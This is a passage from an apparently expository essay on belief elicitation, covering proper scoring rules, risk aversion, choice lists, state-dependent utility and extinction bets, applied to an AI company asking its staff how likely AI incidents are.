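Savage showed in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971) that all proper scoring rules have the same structure. In *ExpEcon Methods*, the economist Healy (2026) builds this structure from simple choices. Suppose we let someone choose between $100 if an event happens and $100 if it doesn't. Her choice shows which side of 50% her belief is on. If we add a third option of $75 for certain, a person who only cares about expected payment will take it when her belief is between 25% and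 75%. Adding more options can narrow the range further.

The quadratic rule with a $100 stake is a menu of this kind, with one option for every possible report. Here are five of those options, with their value to someone who believes the probability is 25%.

| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if not | Expected payment at a belief of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $75 |
| 25% | $43.75 | $93.75 | $81.25 |
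| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 75% | $93.75 | $43.75 | $56.25 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $25 |

If we plot the expected payment from one option against the person's belief, we get a straight line. The best option at each belief is the one with the highest line, and the upper edge of all these lines is a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards. Savage proved that a rule is proper exactly when each option's line touches such a curve, G, at the matching belief and lies nowhere above it. Where the curve is smooth, the payments for a report of q are

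G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens, and G(q) − qG′(q) if it doesn't,

where G′ is the slope. For the quadratic rule, G(q) is 1 − q + q², and putting this into the two formulas gives back the payments above. Honesty is best because a tangent to a convex curve never rises above it. At a belief of p, the option for p lies on the curve and every other option lies on or below it. If the curve has no straight stretches, the other options are all strictly below.

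A scoring rule is therefore a way of inferring beliefs from preferences. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2016), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, point out that we needn't ask a person to report a belief, because we can ask her to choose from the menu. Every item on it is an act in Savage's sense. A single bet at stated odds is a menu with two items, take it or leave it. Menus differ in what we have to assume to infer a probability from a choice. When the researcher compared the incident ticket with a draw from a bag, both offered the same $100, so it didn't matter how much she valued money. The quadratic rule pays a different sum for each report, so we also have to assume something about how she values money.

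### Weak incentives for rare events

If the researcher believes the risk is 3% but reports 1%, a quadratic scoring rule lowers her expected payment by 0.02², or 0.0004, of the stake, which is 40 cents on $1,000.

Splitting the rule into small bets shows why a wrong report costs her so little. Suppose we promise her $1,000 if there is no incident, and also offer to sell her up to 100 tickets that each pay $20 if there is one. The first ticket costs 10 cents, the second 30 cents, the third 50 cents, and so on. Buying three tickets gives her exactly the payments for a quadratic report of 3%, which are $59.10 with an incident and $999.10 without. Since she thinks each ticket is worth 60 cents, she should buy the first three and leave the fourth, which costs 70 cents. If she reports 1%, she buys only the first and gives up expected gains of 30 cents and 10 cents. That 40-cent loss is too small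 to get anyone to spend an afternoon reading incident reports. To make the same error cost $40, the company would have to stake $100,000.

The logarithmic rule penalizes errors about rare events relatively more heavily. Reporting 1% instead of 3% lowers her expected score by 0.0132, about 16 times as much as reporting 48% instead of 50%. The quadratic rule penalizes these two errors equally. But if she reports 0% and there is an incident, her logarithmic score is minus infinity, a penalty no employer can collect. The company could accept only reports between 0.1% and 99.9% and scale the payments to run from zero to about $1,000. Reporting 1% instead of 3% would then cost her an expected $1.91, and reporting 48% instead of 50% would cost her an expected 12 cents.

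Misreporting a belief p by a small amount e lowers the expected payment by about ½e²G″(p), where G″ measures how sharply the curve G bends. If payments have to stay between 0 and 1, the slope of G can rise only from −1 to 1 over the whole range of beliefs, so stronger incentives in one place mean weaker ones elsewhere. The quadratic rule bends equally everywhere, and Healy shows that this makes its weakest incentive as strong as possible. A company that only cares about rare events would do better with a curve that bends mostly near zero.

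In the extreme case, all the bending is at one point. Suppose we offer the researcher's colleague a choice between $1,000 if there is an incident and $30.93 if there isn't. Someone who thinks the probability of an incident is 3% would value the two equally. If the colleague thinks it is 1%, he values the first at $10 and the second at $30.62, so choosing the first would cost him more than $20 in expected value. We learn only whether his probability is above or below 3%, but he has a much better reason to get that right.

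The choice of scoring rule also matters when a survey offers only a few fixed percentages. According to Healy, rescaled quadratic rules are the only proper ones under which the best answer on an evenly spaced scale is always the one nearest the person's belief. Under the logarithmic rule, someone choosing between 1% and 5% should switch from 1% to 5% when their belief passes about 2.5%, instead of the midpoint of 3%.

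### How risk aversion distorts the report

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the person maximizes her expected payment. Suppose instead that she values money by its square root, has no other wealth, and thinks an event has a 2% chance. Under the quadratic rule, she chooses q to maximize

p√(2q − q²) + (1 − p)√(1 − q²),

where 2q − q² is the same payment as 1 − (1 − q)². Setting the slope to zero gives

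p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × √[(2q − q²)/(1 − q²)].

If she believes the probability is 2%, p is 0.02 and the left side is 0.0204. With q at 0.0574, the right side is 0.0609 × 0.3345, which is also 0.0204, so she reports about 5.7%, nearly three times what she believes. If she believes the probability is 90%, the left side is 9. With q at 0.834, the right side is 5.02 × 1.787, or about 8.98, so she reports about 83%.

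She overstates the risk as a form of insurance. With a $1,000 stake, an honest report of 2% would pay her $39.60 if the event happened. Reporting 5.74% raises this to about $111.50 and costs her only about $2.90 if the event doesn't happen.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that under any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, risk-averse people who maximize expected utility report something between their belief and 50%, and move closer to 50% the more risk-averse they are. A company that paid such staff in cash under these rules would overestimate rare dangers. When staff instead choose between a prize for an incident and a prize for a draw from a bag with known odds, aversion to unknown odds would make the company underestimate those dangers. The two methods could therefore give quite different figures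 for people with the same beliefs.

The size of the distortion depends on what else she owns. If she had $100,000 in savings and thought of the $1,000 stake as a small addition to them, she would report 2.01%. But Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller note that experimental subjects are significantly risk-averse even about small gambles, so it isn't safe to assume people think this way.

Savage's first answer was to keep the stakes small. In a passage that Carvalho quotes, he called the assumption that people value money in proportion to its amount "presumably tolerable if only moderate sums of money are involved". This works for some people. Chambers and colleagues calculate that, with payments between $0 and $10, someone with a fairly high aversion to risk that doesn't change with wealth will report within about 10% of her true probability. If she believed the risk was 2%, she would report 2.2%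 at most. But smaller stakes don't help with the person who has square-root values and no other wealth, who reports 5.7% whether the stake is $1 or $1,000. Smaller stakes also weaken incentives that are already weak. With a $10 stake, the error that cost the researcher 40 cents would cost her less than half a cent.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Savage's other answer was to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2009) turned this into a general method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. The researcher reports q, her probability of an incident. Once it is known whether an incident happened, the company draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins the prize if her squared error is below that number. If she reports 3% and there is no incident, her squared error is 0.0009 and she has a 99.91% chance of winning. If there is an incident, her squared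 error is 0.9409 and her chance is 5.91%.

Given her belief of 3%, her overall chance of winning is 0.97 × 99.91% + 0.03 × 5.91%, or 97.09%. In general it is 1 − p + 2pq − q², the same expression as before, and it is highest when she reports her true belief. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, the only preference that matters is that she would rather win it. Hossain and Okui show that the method can also work for people who don't maximize expected utility, including some who follow prospect theory. They warn that it fails if she has some other stake in the event.

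The main assumption is that she multiplies her own 3% probability of an incident by the known 5.91% chance of the prize, and treats the result like any other known chance. Healy calls this subjective-objective reduction. He proves that the binarized quadratic rule makes honest reporting the best choice in all its rescaled versions only for people who do this. Someone who dislikes unknown odds, like most people in Ellsberg's example, may not combine the chances this way.

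The menu can also mislead respondents. For someone who believes 5%, moving the report from 5% to 25% raises the chance of the prize from 9.75% to 43.75% if the event happens, and lowers it only from 99.75% to 93.75% if it doesn't. The move reduces her overall chance of the prize by four percentage points, but it looks attractive if she forgets that the event is unlikely. Healy shows that redesigning the rule can't remove this feature. At a belief of 5%, any smooth proper rule must offer about 19 units more if the event happens for each unit given up if it doesn't, because at any other ratio a small change in the report would be worth making. Respondents who compare the two changes without weighing them by likelihood will report closer to 50%, much as risk-averse people do under cash payments.

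### Matching by a random draw

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised a way to find the lowest price at which someone would sell something. The owner names a price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells for the offered amount. Her price affects whether she sells but not how much she gets, so she has no reason to exaggerate it.

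Edi Karni set out a version for probabilities in 2009, and Hossain and Okui note that David Grether had suggested the same mechanism in 1981. The researcher reports a probability q of an incident, and the company draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is below q, she gets a ticket that pays a prize if the incident happens. Otherwise, she gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability r. This is equivalent to giving her the fixed list of draws from the bag and paying out one row at random, so her report is her matching probability.

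Suppose she believes 3% but reports 1%. This matters only if r falls between 1% and 3%, which happens 2% of the time. In those cases her chance of the prize averages 2% instead of 3%, so her overall chance falls by 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002. That is half the loss under the binarized rule. But the company can draw r from a narrower range without making honesty any less attractive. If r is always between 0 and 10%, the same error lowers her chance by 0.002, an expected loss of $2 on a $1,000 prize. The drawback is that everyone who believes more than 10% will give the same answer.

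Healy says in *Explaining the BDM* that this kind of mechanism requires only that people never choose dominated gambles. If an employee would rather have the ticket than a 2% chance, switching to the 2% chance on that row leaves her worse off if the row comes up and no better off otherwise. She doesn't have to multiply chances. *ExpEcon Methods* includes a proof that this requirement is weaker than the binarized rule's. According to *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists*, no other method can get the same information with weaker assumptions.

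This is a strong argument for choice lists, but Healy defines a person's belief as her matching probability, which makes a dislike of unknown odds part of the belief. A researcher who thinks an incident has a 3% chance, but finds the ticket only as good as 2 marked balls in 100, will honestly report 2%. To treat her report as the chance she gives the incident, we must also assume probabilistic sophistication, which means that her choices depend on events only through the probabilities she gives them. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* attributes this assumption to Karni. A company can partly check it by also asking about the opposite event.

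### Payments designed for a known attitude to risk

If the company knows how the respondent values money, it can keep paying in cash but change the amounts, as the statistician Robert Winkler suggested in 1969. For example, if she values an amount of money at its square root, the company can square each quadratic payment. She then values the payment at the original score, so an honest report is again her best choice.

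This works only if the company is right about how she values money. If she actually values it in proportion to its amount, the squared payments will lead her to report 3p − 1 when her belief p is between one third and two thirds, and zero when it is below one third. An employee who thinks a disaster has a 30% chance would then do best by reporting a 0% chance.

Another problem, which Carvalho found, is that some people use decision weights in place of probabilities and typically give unlikely outcomes too much weight. Even if the company knows exactly how such a person values money, she does best by reporting her decision weight instead of her belief. Under one well-known estimate of the weights, by Tversky and Kahneman, someone who thinks an outcome has a 2% chance would report about 13%. Matching probabilities don't have this problem.

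The company can also keep the payments unchanged and correct the reports afterwards, as Theo Offerman and colleagues suggested in 2009. It could first ask an employee to report probabilities for draws with known odds. If she says 5.7% when the chance is 2%, the company treats a 5.7% report from her about an incident as 2%. This assumes that she distorts unknown odds in the same way as known ones.

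In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) proved a version of Savage's theorem for people with exponential utility. Such people value a payment of z at −e^(−θz), where a higher θ means more aversion to risk, and they rank gambles the same way however much money they already have. A scoring rule with payments s is proper for them exactly when the values e^(−θs) come from lines touching a positive concave curve from above.

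One way to build such a rule is to take any proper score S between 0 and 1 and pay

−(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))S].

A binarized scoring rule turns a score S into a chance S of winning a prize. The rule can pay cash instead if each lottery is replaced by the amount that the person values exactly as much. For someone with exponential utility and risk aversion θ = ln 2, with money measured in units of $1,000, a score of 0.5 earns $415 for certain instead of a 50% chance of $1,000.

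An employer will rarely know θ, so Liu and Saona also worked out which rules are proper at every level of aversion. Apart from special cases for reports of exactly 0% or 100%, there are only two kinds. One pays the same whatever she reports. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome she called more likely happens and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't, so her report shows only whether she puts the probability above or below 50%. For rare dangers, this is no better than the Opus 4.6 survey, whose lowest option was "below 50%". Nicolas Lambert had found a similar limit for a broader class of people in 2011, and showed that paying in lotteries avoids it. A company that wants to tell 2% from 20% must therefore either know its staff's attitudes to risk or pay them in lotteries.

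Liu and Saona also asked which rule gives people the most reason to do costly research before they answer. In their example, a project has a 50% chance of success, and an assessment will move that to 75% or 25%. An analyst gets 1 for naming the right outcome and 0 otherwise. If she is risk-neutral, she will pay up to 0.25 for the assessment. If her risk aversion, θ, is ln 2, she will pay slightly more, up to 0.263, but if she is extremely risk-averse, she will pay almost nothing.

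The best rule for encouraging research has its only bend at the prior, the probability that everyone accepts before the research. All reports above the prior earn one set of payments, and all reports below it earn another. For a risk-neutral person and a prior of 3%, the choice between $1,000 and $30.93 is an example. It gives staff the strongest reason to investigate whether 3% is too high or too low, but no reason to say by how much. Adding a small quadratic payment would give a risk-neutral person a reason to report the exact figure too, but would slightly weaken the incentive to investigate.

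### What a market price measures

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance will want to buy at 20 cents and sell at 40 cents. The price settles where the number of shares people want to buy equals the number others want to sell, and people often read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance.

Suppose ten traders have $100 each. Eight think an event has a 5% chance and two think it has a 40% chance, and all of them spend everything they have on the side they think is underpriced. If a share that pays $1 if the event happens costs 20 cents, the two traders who think the chance is 40% can buy 1,000 shares. The other eight can buy 1,000 shares that pay $1 if the event doesn't happen, at 80 cents each. Both sides buy the same number of shares, so the price is 20 cents, although nobody believes the chance is 20% and the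 average belief is 12%.

If the same ten people value money by its logarithm, they will stake only part of their $100, and the price will be 12 cents. This equals their average belief because they all have the same amount of money. Richer traders would move the price closer to their own beliefs. The price therefore depends on traders' wealth and tolerance for risk as well as their beliefs.

Some markets have an automated market maker, a program that accepts trades at any time and raises its price as people buy. If it uses the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price from 1% to 3% earns the difference between the scores for those two reports. If she is risk-neutral and has enough money, she has a reason to keep trading until the price equals her own belief. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that larger stakes in such a market may make risk-averse traders stop when the price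 is further from their beliefs.

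## When the respondent has a stake in the outcome

An AI company can't remove its employees' interest in an incident the way Savage removed the man's interest in the eggs. A serious incident could wipe out their shares, cost them their jobs or put them in danger, and any of these can change what a prize is worth to them. Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when the value she places on the same amount of money depends on whether an event happens. Her bets then reflect both how likely she thinks the event is and how useful money would be to her if it happened.

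### The price of a small bet

Take an employee who believes that an event has probability p. An extra dollar is worth a to her if the event happens and b if it doesn't. She can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays $1 if the event happens. If it does, she gains 1 − x dollars, each worth a. If it doesn't, she loses x dollars, each worth b. She is indifferent when

p·a·(1 − x) = (1 − p)·b·x,

so her price is

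x = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

When a and b are equal, x is p. But suppose she gives the event a 10% chance, and it is a disaster that would leave little to spend money on, so a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to her. Her price is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.9), or 2.7 cents, and we would infer a belief of 2.7%. If the event would instead wipe out her shares and make each remaining dollar worth three times as much to her, her price is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 cents, and we would infer 25%.

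Stakes can bias people's prices in opposite directions for the same event. For example, two engineers might both see a 10% chance that AI will take over their company's research within a year. Both value money by its logarithm, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when they are twice as rich. One owns shares and would become four times as rich if it happened, so she would pay 2.7 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in that case. The other is a contractor who would lose his work and be left with a third of the wealth he would otherwise have, so he would pay 25 cents. Their prices differ by a factor of about nine even though they agree on the probability. Smaller stakes distort the price less. A third engineer who gives the same probability and values money the same way, but whose wealth would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million, would pay 12.9 cents.

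Changing the elicitation method doesn't remove the bias. For each dollar of a small prize, a bet on the event is worth p·a to the employee, and a draw that pays with known chance r is worth r(p·a + (1 − p)·b). These are equal when r = x, so her matching probability has the same bias as her price. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) derives the same distortion for the quadratic scoring rule. Paying her in chances to win a prize removes the effect of risk aversion, but the prize's value to her can still depend on whether the event happens.

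Tsakas adapts an example from letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, because a dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she thought he had a 90% chance of recovering. Savage agreed that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

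### Why the postulates allow many probabilities

Savage's postulate of state-independence doesn't rule this out, because it covers only how a person ranks consequences. The paralysed man's wife prefers more money to less whether or not he recovers, so she satisfies the postulate.

Suppose a researcher's choices between bets fit a 3% probability of an AI incident, with a dollar worth 1 to her whether or not it happens. The same choices fit a 30% probability equally well if a dollar is worth 0.1 to her after an incident and about 1.386 otherwise. Her choices depend only on probability multiplied by value, and these products are the same under both descriptions: 0.03 × 1 = 0.30 × 0.1, and 0.97 × 1 ≈ 0.70 × 1.386. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if we assume that the value of money doesn't depend on the event, and no choice between bets can test that assumption.

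No payment formula can therefore solve the problem by itself. Someone who believes 3% and someone who believes 30% could make the same choice from every menu of bets. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could even describe everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates as having the same beliefs, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to what they value. We can still learn from their choices how they rank consequences and how averse they are to risk.

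Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the supposedly unique probability we infer from someone's preferences depends on which prizes we treat as having a constant value. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains their argument with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event. Dollars and company shares could work the same way. Suppose a share will be worth $50 if there is an incident and $100 if there isn't, and an employee's bets in dollars imply a 50% chance of an incident. If we offer her small bets that pay in shares, she will value a share paid only if there is an incident the same as a one-in-three chance of a share whether or not an incident happens. If we treated shares as the constant prize, we would infer a probability of one third. Both figures describe the same preferences, and her choices give us no reason to treat the dollar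 as the right unit.

Some theorists have replied that this doesn't matter, because all the descriptions predict the same choices. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict how the employee will bet, but Tsakas gives a case in which it fails. The paralysed man's employer relies on the opinion of the man's wife, and will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%. If the employer infers 90% from her insurance decision, he will extend the contract even though she believes the chance is 10%. A company deciding whether to release a model is in the same position because it wants to know how likely an incident is, rather than how its staff will bet.

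### Small payments are not enough

De Finetti thought that if payments were small enough, we could ignore how people value money. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the person's wealth, apart from the payments for her answers, must also be independent of the event. The formula above shows why small payments aren't enough. It already assumes a tiny bet, and shrinking the bet further doesn't change the ratio of a to b.

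*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes to determine when each gives a person's real probability. A promissory note is a ticket that pays a fixed amount if an event happens.

| How she values money | Outside stake? | Lotteries | Scoring rules and promissory notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | Yes or no | Correct | Correct |
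| Not in proportion | No | Correct | Correct only as payments approach zero |
| Not in proportion | Yes | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

The chapter's most extreme results come from a market at equilibrium, where trading can completely hide a belief. Suppose an employee has $10,000, values money by its logarithm and believes that an event has a 10% chance. Her employer lets her trade in a market where a share that pays $1 if the event happens costs 5 cents. Her best choice is to buy about 10,526 shares, which leaves her with $20,000 if the event happens and $9,474 if it doesn't. A dollar is then worth less than half as much to her if the event happens as if it doesn't, so she values one more share at only 5 cents. If she had believed 30%, she would have bought more shares and still valued the next one at 5 cents. A company that then offered her a small bet would learn only the market price,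 not her belief.

Real people may not hedge so precisely. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, combined theory with an experiment on people who had a financial stake in the event they were predicting or could hedge their predictions. They found "complex distortions" in the reported beliefs, which suggests a company couldn't correct its staff's answers with one standard adjustment.

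### Correcting for the stake

If the company knew the ratio of a to b, it could work back from the price to the belief. Someone who names 2.7 cents and has a ratio of one quarter puts the probability at 10%. But if the company wrongly thought the ratio was one half, it would infer 5.3%. To know the ratio, it would need to know what shares, savings and job prospects the employee has, how each depends on the event, and how much she would value a dollar in each case. Few employees would want to tell their employer all of this.

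In 1983 Edi Karni and colleagues proposed estimating the ratio from hypothetical choices, in which people imagine that the event has a given probability. For example, the company could ask what she would pay for the ticket if the event had a 50% chance. With a ratio of one quarter, she should answer 20 cents. That price implies odds of 0.20 to 0.80, which gives us the ratio, and we could then use it to correct her real price of 2.7 cents to a probability of 10%. But she has to predict how she would bet if she held a different belief, and nobody can pay her for predicting accurately. If she can make that prediction reliably, she can probably also state her probability directly.

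Karni also looked for ways to use real payments. According to Tsakas, one method from 1999 assumes a limit to how much utility money can provide, and its estimate gets closer to the respondent's true belief as the payments grow. The estimate is exact only if payments are unlimited, so the company would have to offer extremely large sums or make the choices hypothetical again.

Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, proposed a method like this and a second one that treats the outside stake as a hidden payment that depends on the event. The second method infers the size of that payment from the person's choices and then elicits her belief in the usual way. This might work for an employee whose only stake is her shares. As Tsakas objects, it takes a lot of data, and it doesn't cover people who care about the event itself.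 For example, it wouldn't work for someone who fears for her family's safety, because her stake isn't a payment.

In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze suggested that we could identify the beliefs of people who can influence an event by watching how they use that influence as the payments change. An AI company would be unwise to try this with incidents, because a ticket that pays a safety engineer if an incident happens gives her a little less reason to prevent it. Jay Lu's 2019 method is safer because we give people information and observe how their choices change, but it requires many choices from each person.

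Another proposal is to have people play an insurance game before they learn anything relevant to the event. It relies on the same effect that hid the employee's belief in the market. Suppose everyone agrees at the start that an incident has a 5% chance, and they trade insurance until each of them would pay 5 cents for one more ticket. An engineer then sees a test result that is three times as likely if an incident is coming as if one isn't. Her odds triple, and the price she would pay rises to 13.6 cents, which matches the correct probability of 13.6% for someone who started at 5% and saw the result. Scoring rules that pay in lottery tickets can then elicit that probability, whatever her original stake was.

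This gives a company the information its staff have gained, which may be all it needs. But it works only if everyone starts from the same known probability, plays the game as theory predicts and updates correctly. AI company staff already have years of private information about their models, and they don't agree on a starting probability for an AI disaster.

### Asking about something else

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a proxy, a second uncertain fact that the respondent has no reason to care about once she knows how the event turned out. In his example, the paralysed man is entered in a drug trial without knowing it, with an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. We ask his wife how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed.

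Any payment for the first question reaches her in a world where he has recovered, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had. The same is true of the second question in a world where he is still paralysed. An ordinary scoring rule therefore works for each. Suppose she answers 12.5% and 75%. If s is her probability that he recovers during the trial, her answers must average out to the known 50%:

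0.125s + 0.75(1 − s) = 0.5.

This gives s = 0.4. Multiplying it out gives her probability for each combination.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 35% | 15% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

The placebo does nothing, so she believes he has a 10% chance of recovering untreated (5% divided by 50%). We learned this without asking her to bet on his recovery.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) compares the method to instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate a cause's effect using a third factor that affects the outcome only through that cause. Both methods replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Here, we need to assume only that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took once she knows whether he has recovered, rather than that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

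The proxy can also be a piece of evidence that may be worthless. A company could tell an employee that it has received a warning of an incident, with a 50% chance that the warning came from an expert reviewer and a 50% chance that it came from a program that issues warnings at random. It would then ask the employee how likely the warning is to have come from the program if an incident happens, and how likely if none happens.

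For rare events, a small error in the employee's answers can greatly change the probability we infer. Suppose she believes that an incident has a 1% chance, and that a genuine warning would raise this to 5%. Her exact answers would be about 17% if there is an incident and 51% if there isn't. If she rounds the 51% to 50%, we infer that she thinks an incident is impossible, and if she says 52%, we infer a 1.9% chance. Few people can answer such an odd question to within a percentage point. The method looks more useful for events of moderate probability, such as whether a model will pass a test that affects the share price. It also assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly, although Tsakas suggests using separate data on how people update to adjust for those who don't.

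### How serious the problem is

In his 2019 paper, Baccelli argues against two pessimistic views that decision theorists had come to hold about state-dependent utility. One is that it affects every theory of belief equally. The other is that only people who can influence an event reveal their beliefs about it.

We can redescribe the researcher who seems to believe 3% by letting a dollar be worth v to her if there is an incident and w if there isn't. Her new probabilities of an incident and of no incident are then 0.03/v and 0.97/w, which must add up to 1. This equation has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions, including the 30% description above.

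Suppose someone dislikes unknown odds and judges every bet by the worst probability she considers reasonable. She uses 2% when she bets on an incident and 6% when she bets against one. The new description must work for both bets, so 0.02/v + 0.98/w and 0.06/v + 0.94/w must each equal 1, which is true only if v = w = 1. If her choices fit this theory with money worth the same whether or not an incident occurs, no other values of money fit them.

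Baccelli thinks this makes the problem "more complex" but no less serious. His result assumes that the value of money can depend on the event but not also on the particular bet. The problem remains unsolvable for people who maximize expected utility, which many theorists regard as the rational way to choose. And the range from 2% to 6% reflects both the person's beliefs and her dislike of unknown odds, so it still isn't a pure measure of belief.

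The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, drew the more radical conclusion that true probability makes sense only as a basic concept that people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". If he is right, asking a plain question is the right method in principle. The answer doesn't depend on what a dollar is worth after an incident, because no money changes hands. For employees with large shareholdings, this is an advantage over a badly designed bet.

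### Betting on extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case. Prizes are worthless if everyone is dead, so a and the price of the ticket are both zero, however likely the person thinks extinction is.

The sceptic can get round this by paying first, so that the other party can spend the money before any disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface. If either man dies, the bet passes to his heirs.

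This is a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. To see what accepting it tells us, suppose someone receives $100 now and must repay $200 after T years if the world survives. Let r be her discount rate, the annual return at which she would trade money now for money later. She breaks even when her probability of extinction, p, satisfies

100 = (1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)ᵀ, or p = 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ/2.

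Over ten years, raising the discount rate from 5% to 7% lowers her break-even risk from about 18.6% to 1.6%. At rates above about 7.2%, she should take the money even if she is certain that humanity will survive.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet of this kind, which Caplan made in 2026. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. The bet runs for a little under four years, which I round up to four in the table below.

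| Discount rate after inflation | Ten years | Thirteen years (Yudkowsky) | Four years (Colbourn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32.8% | 26.6% | 43.7% |
| 5% | 18.6% | 5.7% | 39.2% |
| 7% | 1.6% | 0% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 26.8% |

The shorter bet is far more informative because interest has less time to build up. If Colbourn could borrow at 5% and cared only about the money, accepting the bet would suggest that he put the risk above 39%. If he could borrow at 10%, it would suggest that he put the risk above 26%. Yudkowsky's acceptance would suggest hardly anything unless we knew his discount rate very precisely.

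Caplan regarded the first bet mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money by 2030 without the bet. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. So we can't measure someone's ordinary discount rate and then subtract it, because her willingness to borrow may already reflect the chance that she will never have to repay.

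Yudkowsky commented that he had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and that he also made this bet to exploit Caplan's winning record to help the world survive. The terms required Caplan to mention this motive when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Other considerations could also move the break-even point. Caplan has to allow for the chance that the borrower won't pay, which reduces the value of the bet to him in the same way as a chance of extinction. If the borrower expects advanced AI to make the survivors rich, he will expect repaying $200 to be a smaller sacrifice than it would be today. If he thinks a dollar will be worth half as much to him by then, he should accept the ten-year bet at a 5% discount rate even if he sees no risk of extinction.

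Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to kill them would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. This is some evidence about people who say they are nearly certain of disaster within a few years. It is weak evidence about an employee who puts the risk at 10%, because she thinks there is a 90% chance she will have to repay, and a bank may not lend to her at a rate that makes borrowing worthwhile.

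### Reputation, loyalty and the release decision

Some stakes have nothing to do with money. Tsakas discusses an adviser to a presidential candidate, who wants the candidate to win and may have political ambitions of her own, and the head of a drug company, who wants its drug to work. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company may have spent two years on a model and be loyal to the team that built it. Her colleagues may think her alarmist if she gives a high probability of disaster and nothing happens, or blame her if she gives a low one and there is a disaster.

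She may also want to influence the decision that her answer informs. This differs from a stake in the event because she gains from the report itself. Suppose a quadratic rule pays her from a $1,000 stake, and she wants to delay the release enough to value each percentage point added to her reported risk at $4. Reporting q instead of her belief p lowers her expected payment by $1,000(q − p)² but is worth $400(q − p) to her. Her best report is 20 percentage points above her belief, so she says 30% when she believes 10%. A colleague who also believed 10% but wanted the release equally strongly would report 0%. The company would have to raise the stake to $20,000 to limit her exaggeration to one point.

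When a respondent with a stake in the outcome is simply asked for a probability, only her honesty and concern for her reputation keep her from exaggerating. Anonymity protects her from her colleagues' disapproval, but it also removes the embarrassment of being caught exaggerating. Using the median of the answers instead of the mean can help more. If the company averages sixteen answers, one person who says 90% instead of 10% raises the result by five percentage points. If it uses the median, she can't raise the result by replacing a figure already above the median with a higher one.

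A biased answer also doesn't prove that someone is being dishonest. People may sincerely come to believe what suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Tsakas warns that researchers can confuse this with the effect of state-dependent utility. Suppose an expert puts the paralysed man's chance of recovery at 10%, and his wife agrees but reports 90% under a scoring rule. An experimenter might conclude that she is deceiving herself. Similarly, if employees who own shares report lower risks than outsiders when a company pays them for accuracy, they may be deceiving themselves, responding rationally to the payments, or right because they know more.

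## Scoring answers that no event will settle

Scoring rules, bets and choice lists all pay out according to what happens, so they can't reward an honest answer to a question that will never resolve. A company can instead pay its staff according to other people's answers. It can do this within days, so the money is worth having even if the question is about human extinction.

Paying employees simply for agreeing with their colleagues would reward those with unusual views for hiding them. Economists have found better formulas, most of which assume that a person's opinion is evidence about other people's. For example, someone who thinks a model is dangerous will usually expect more of her colleagues to think so than someone who thinks it is safe would.

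### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a high score.

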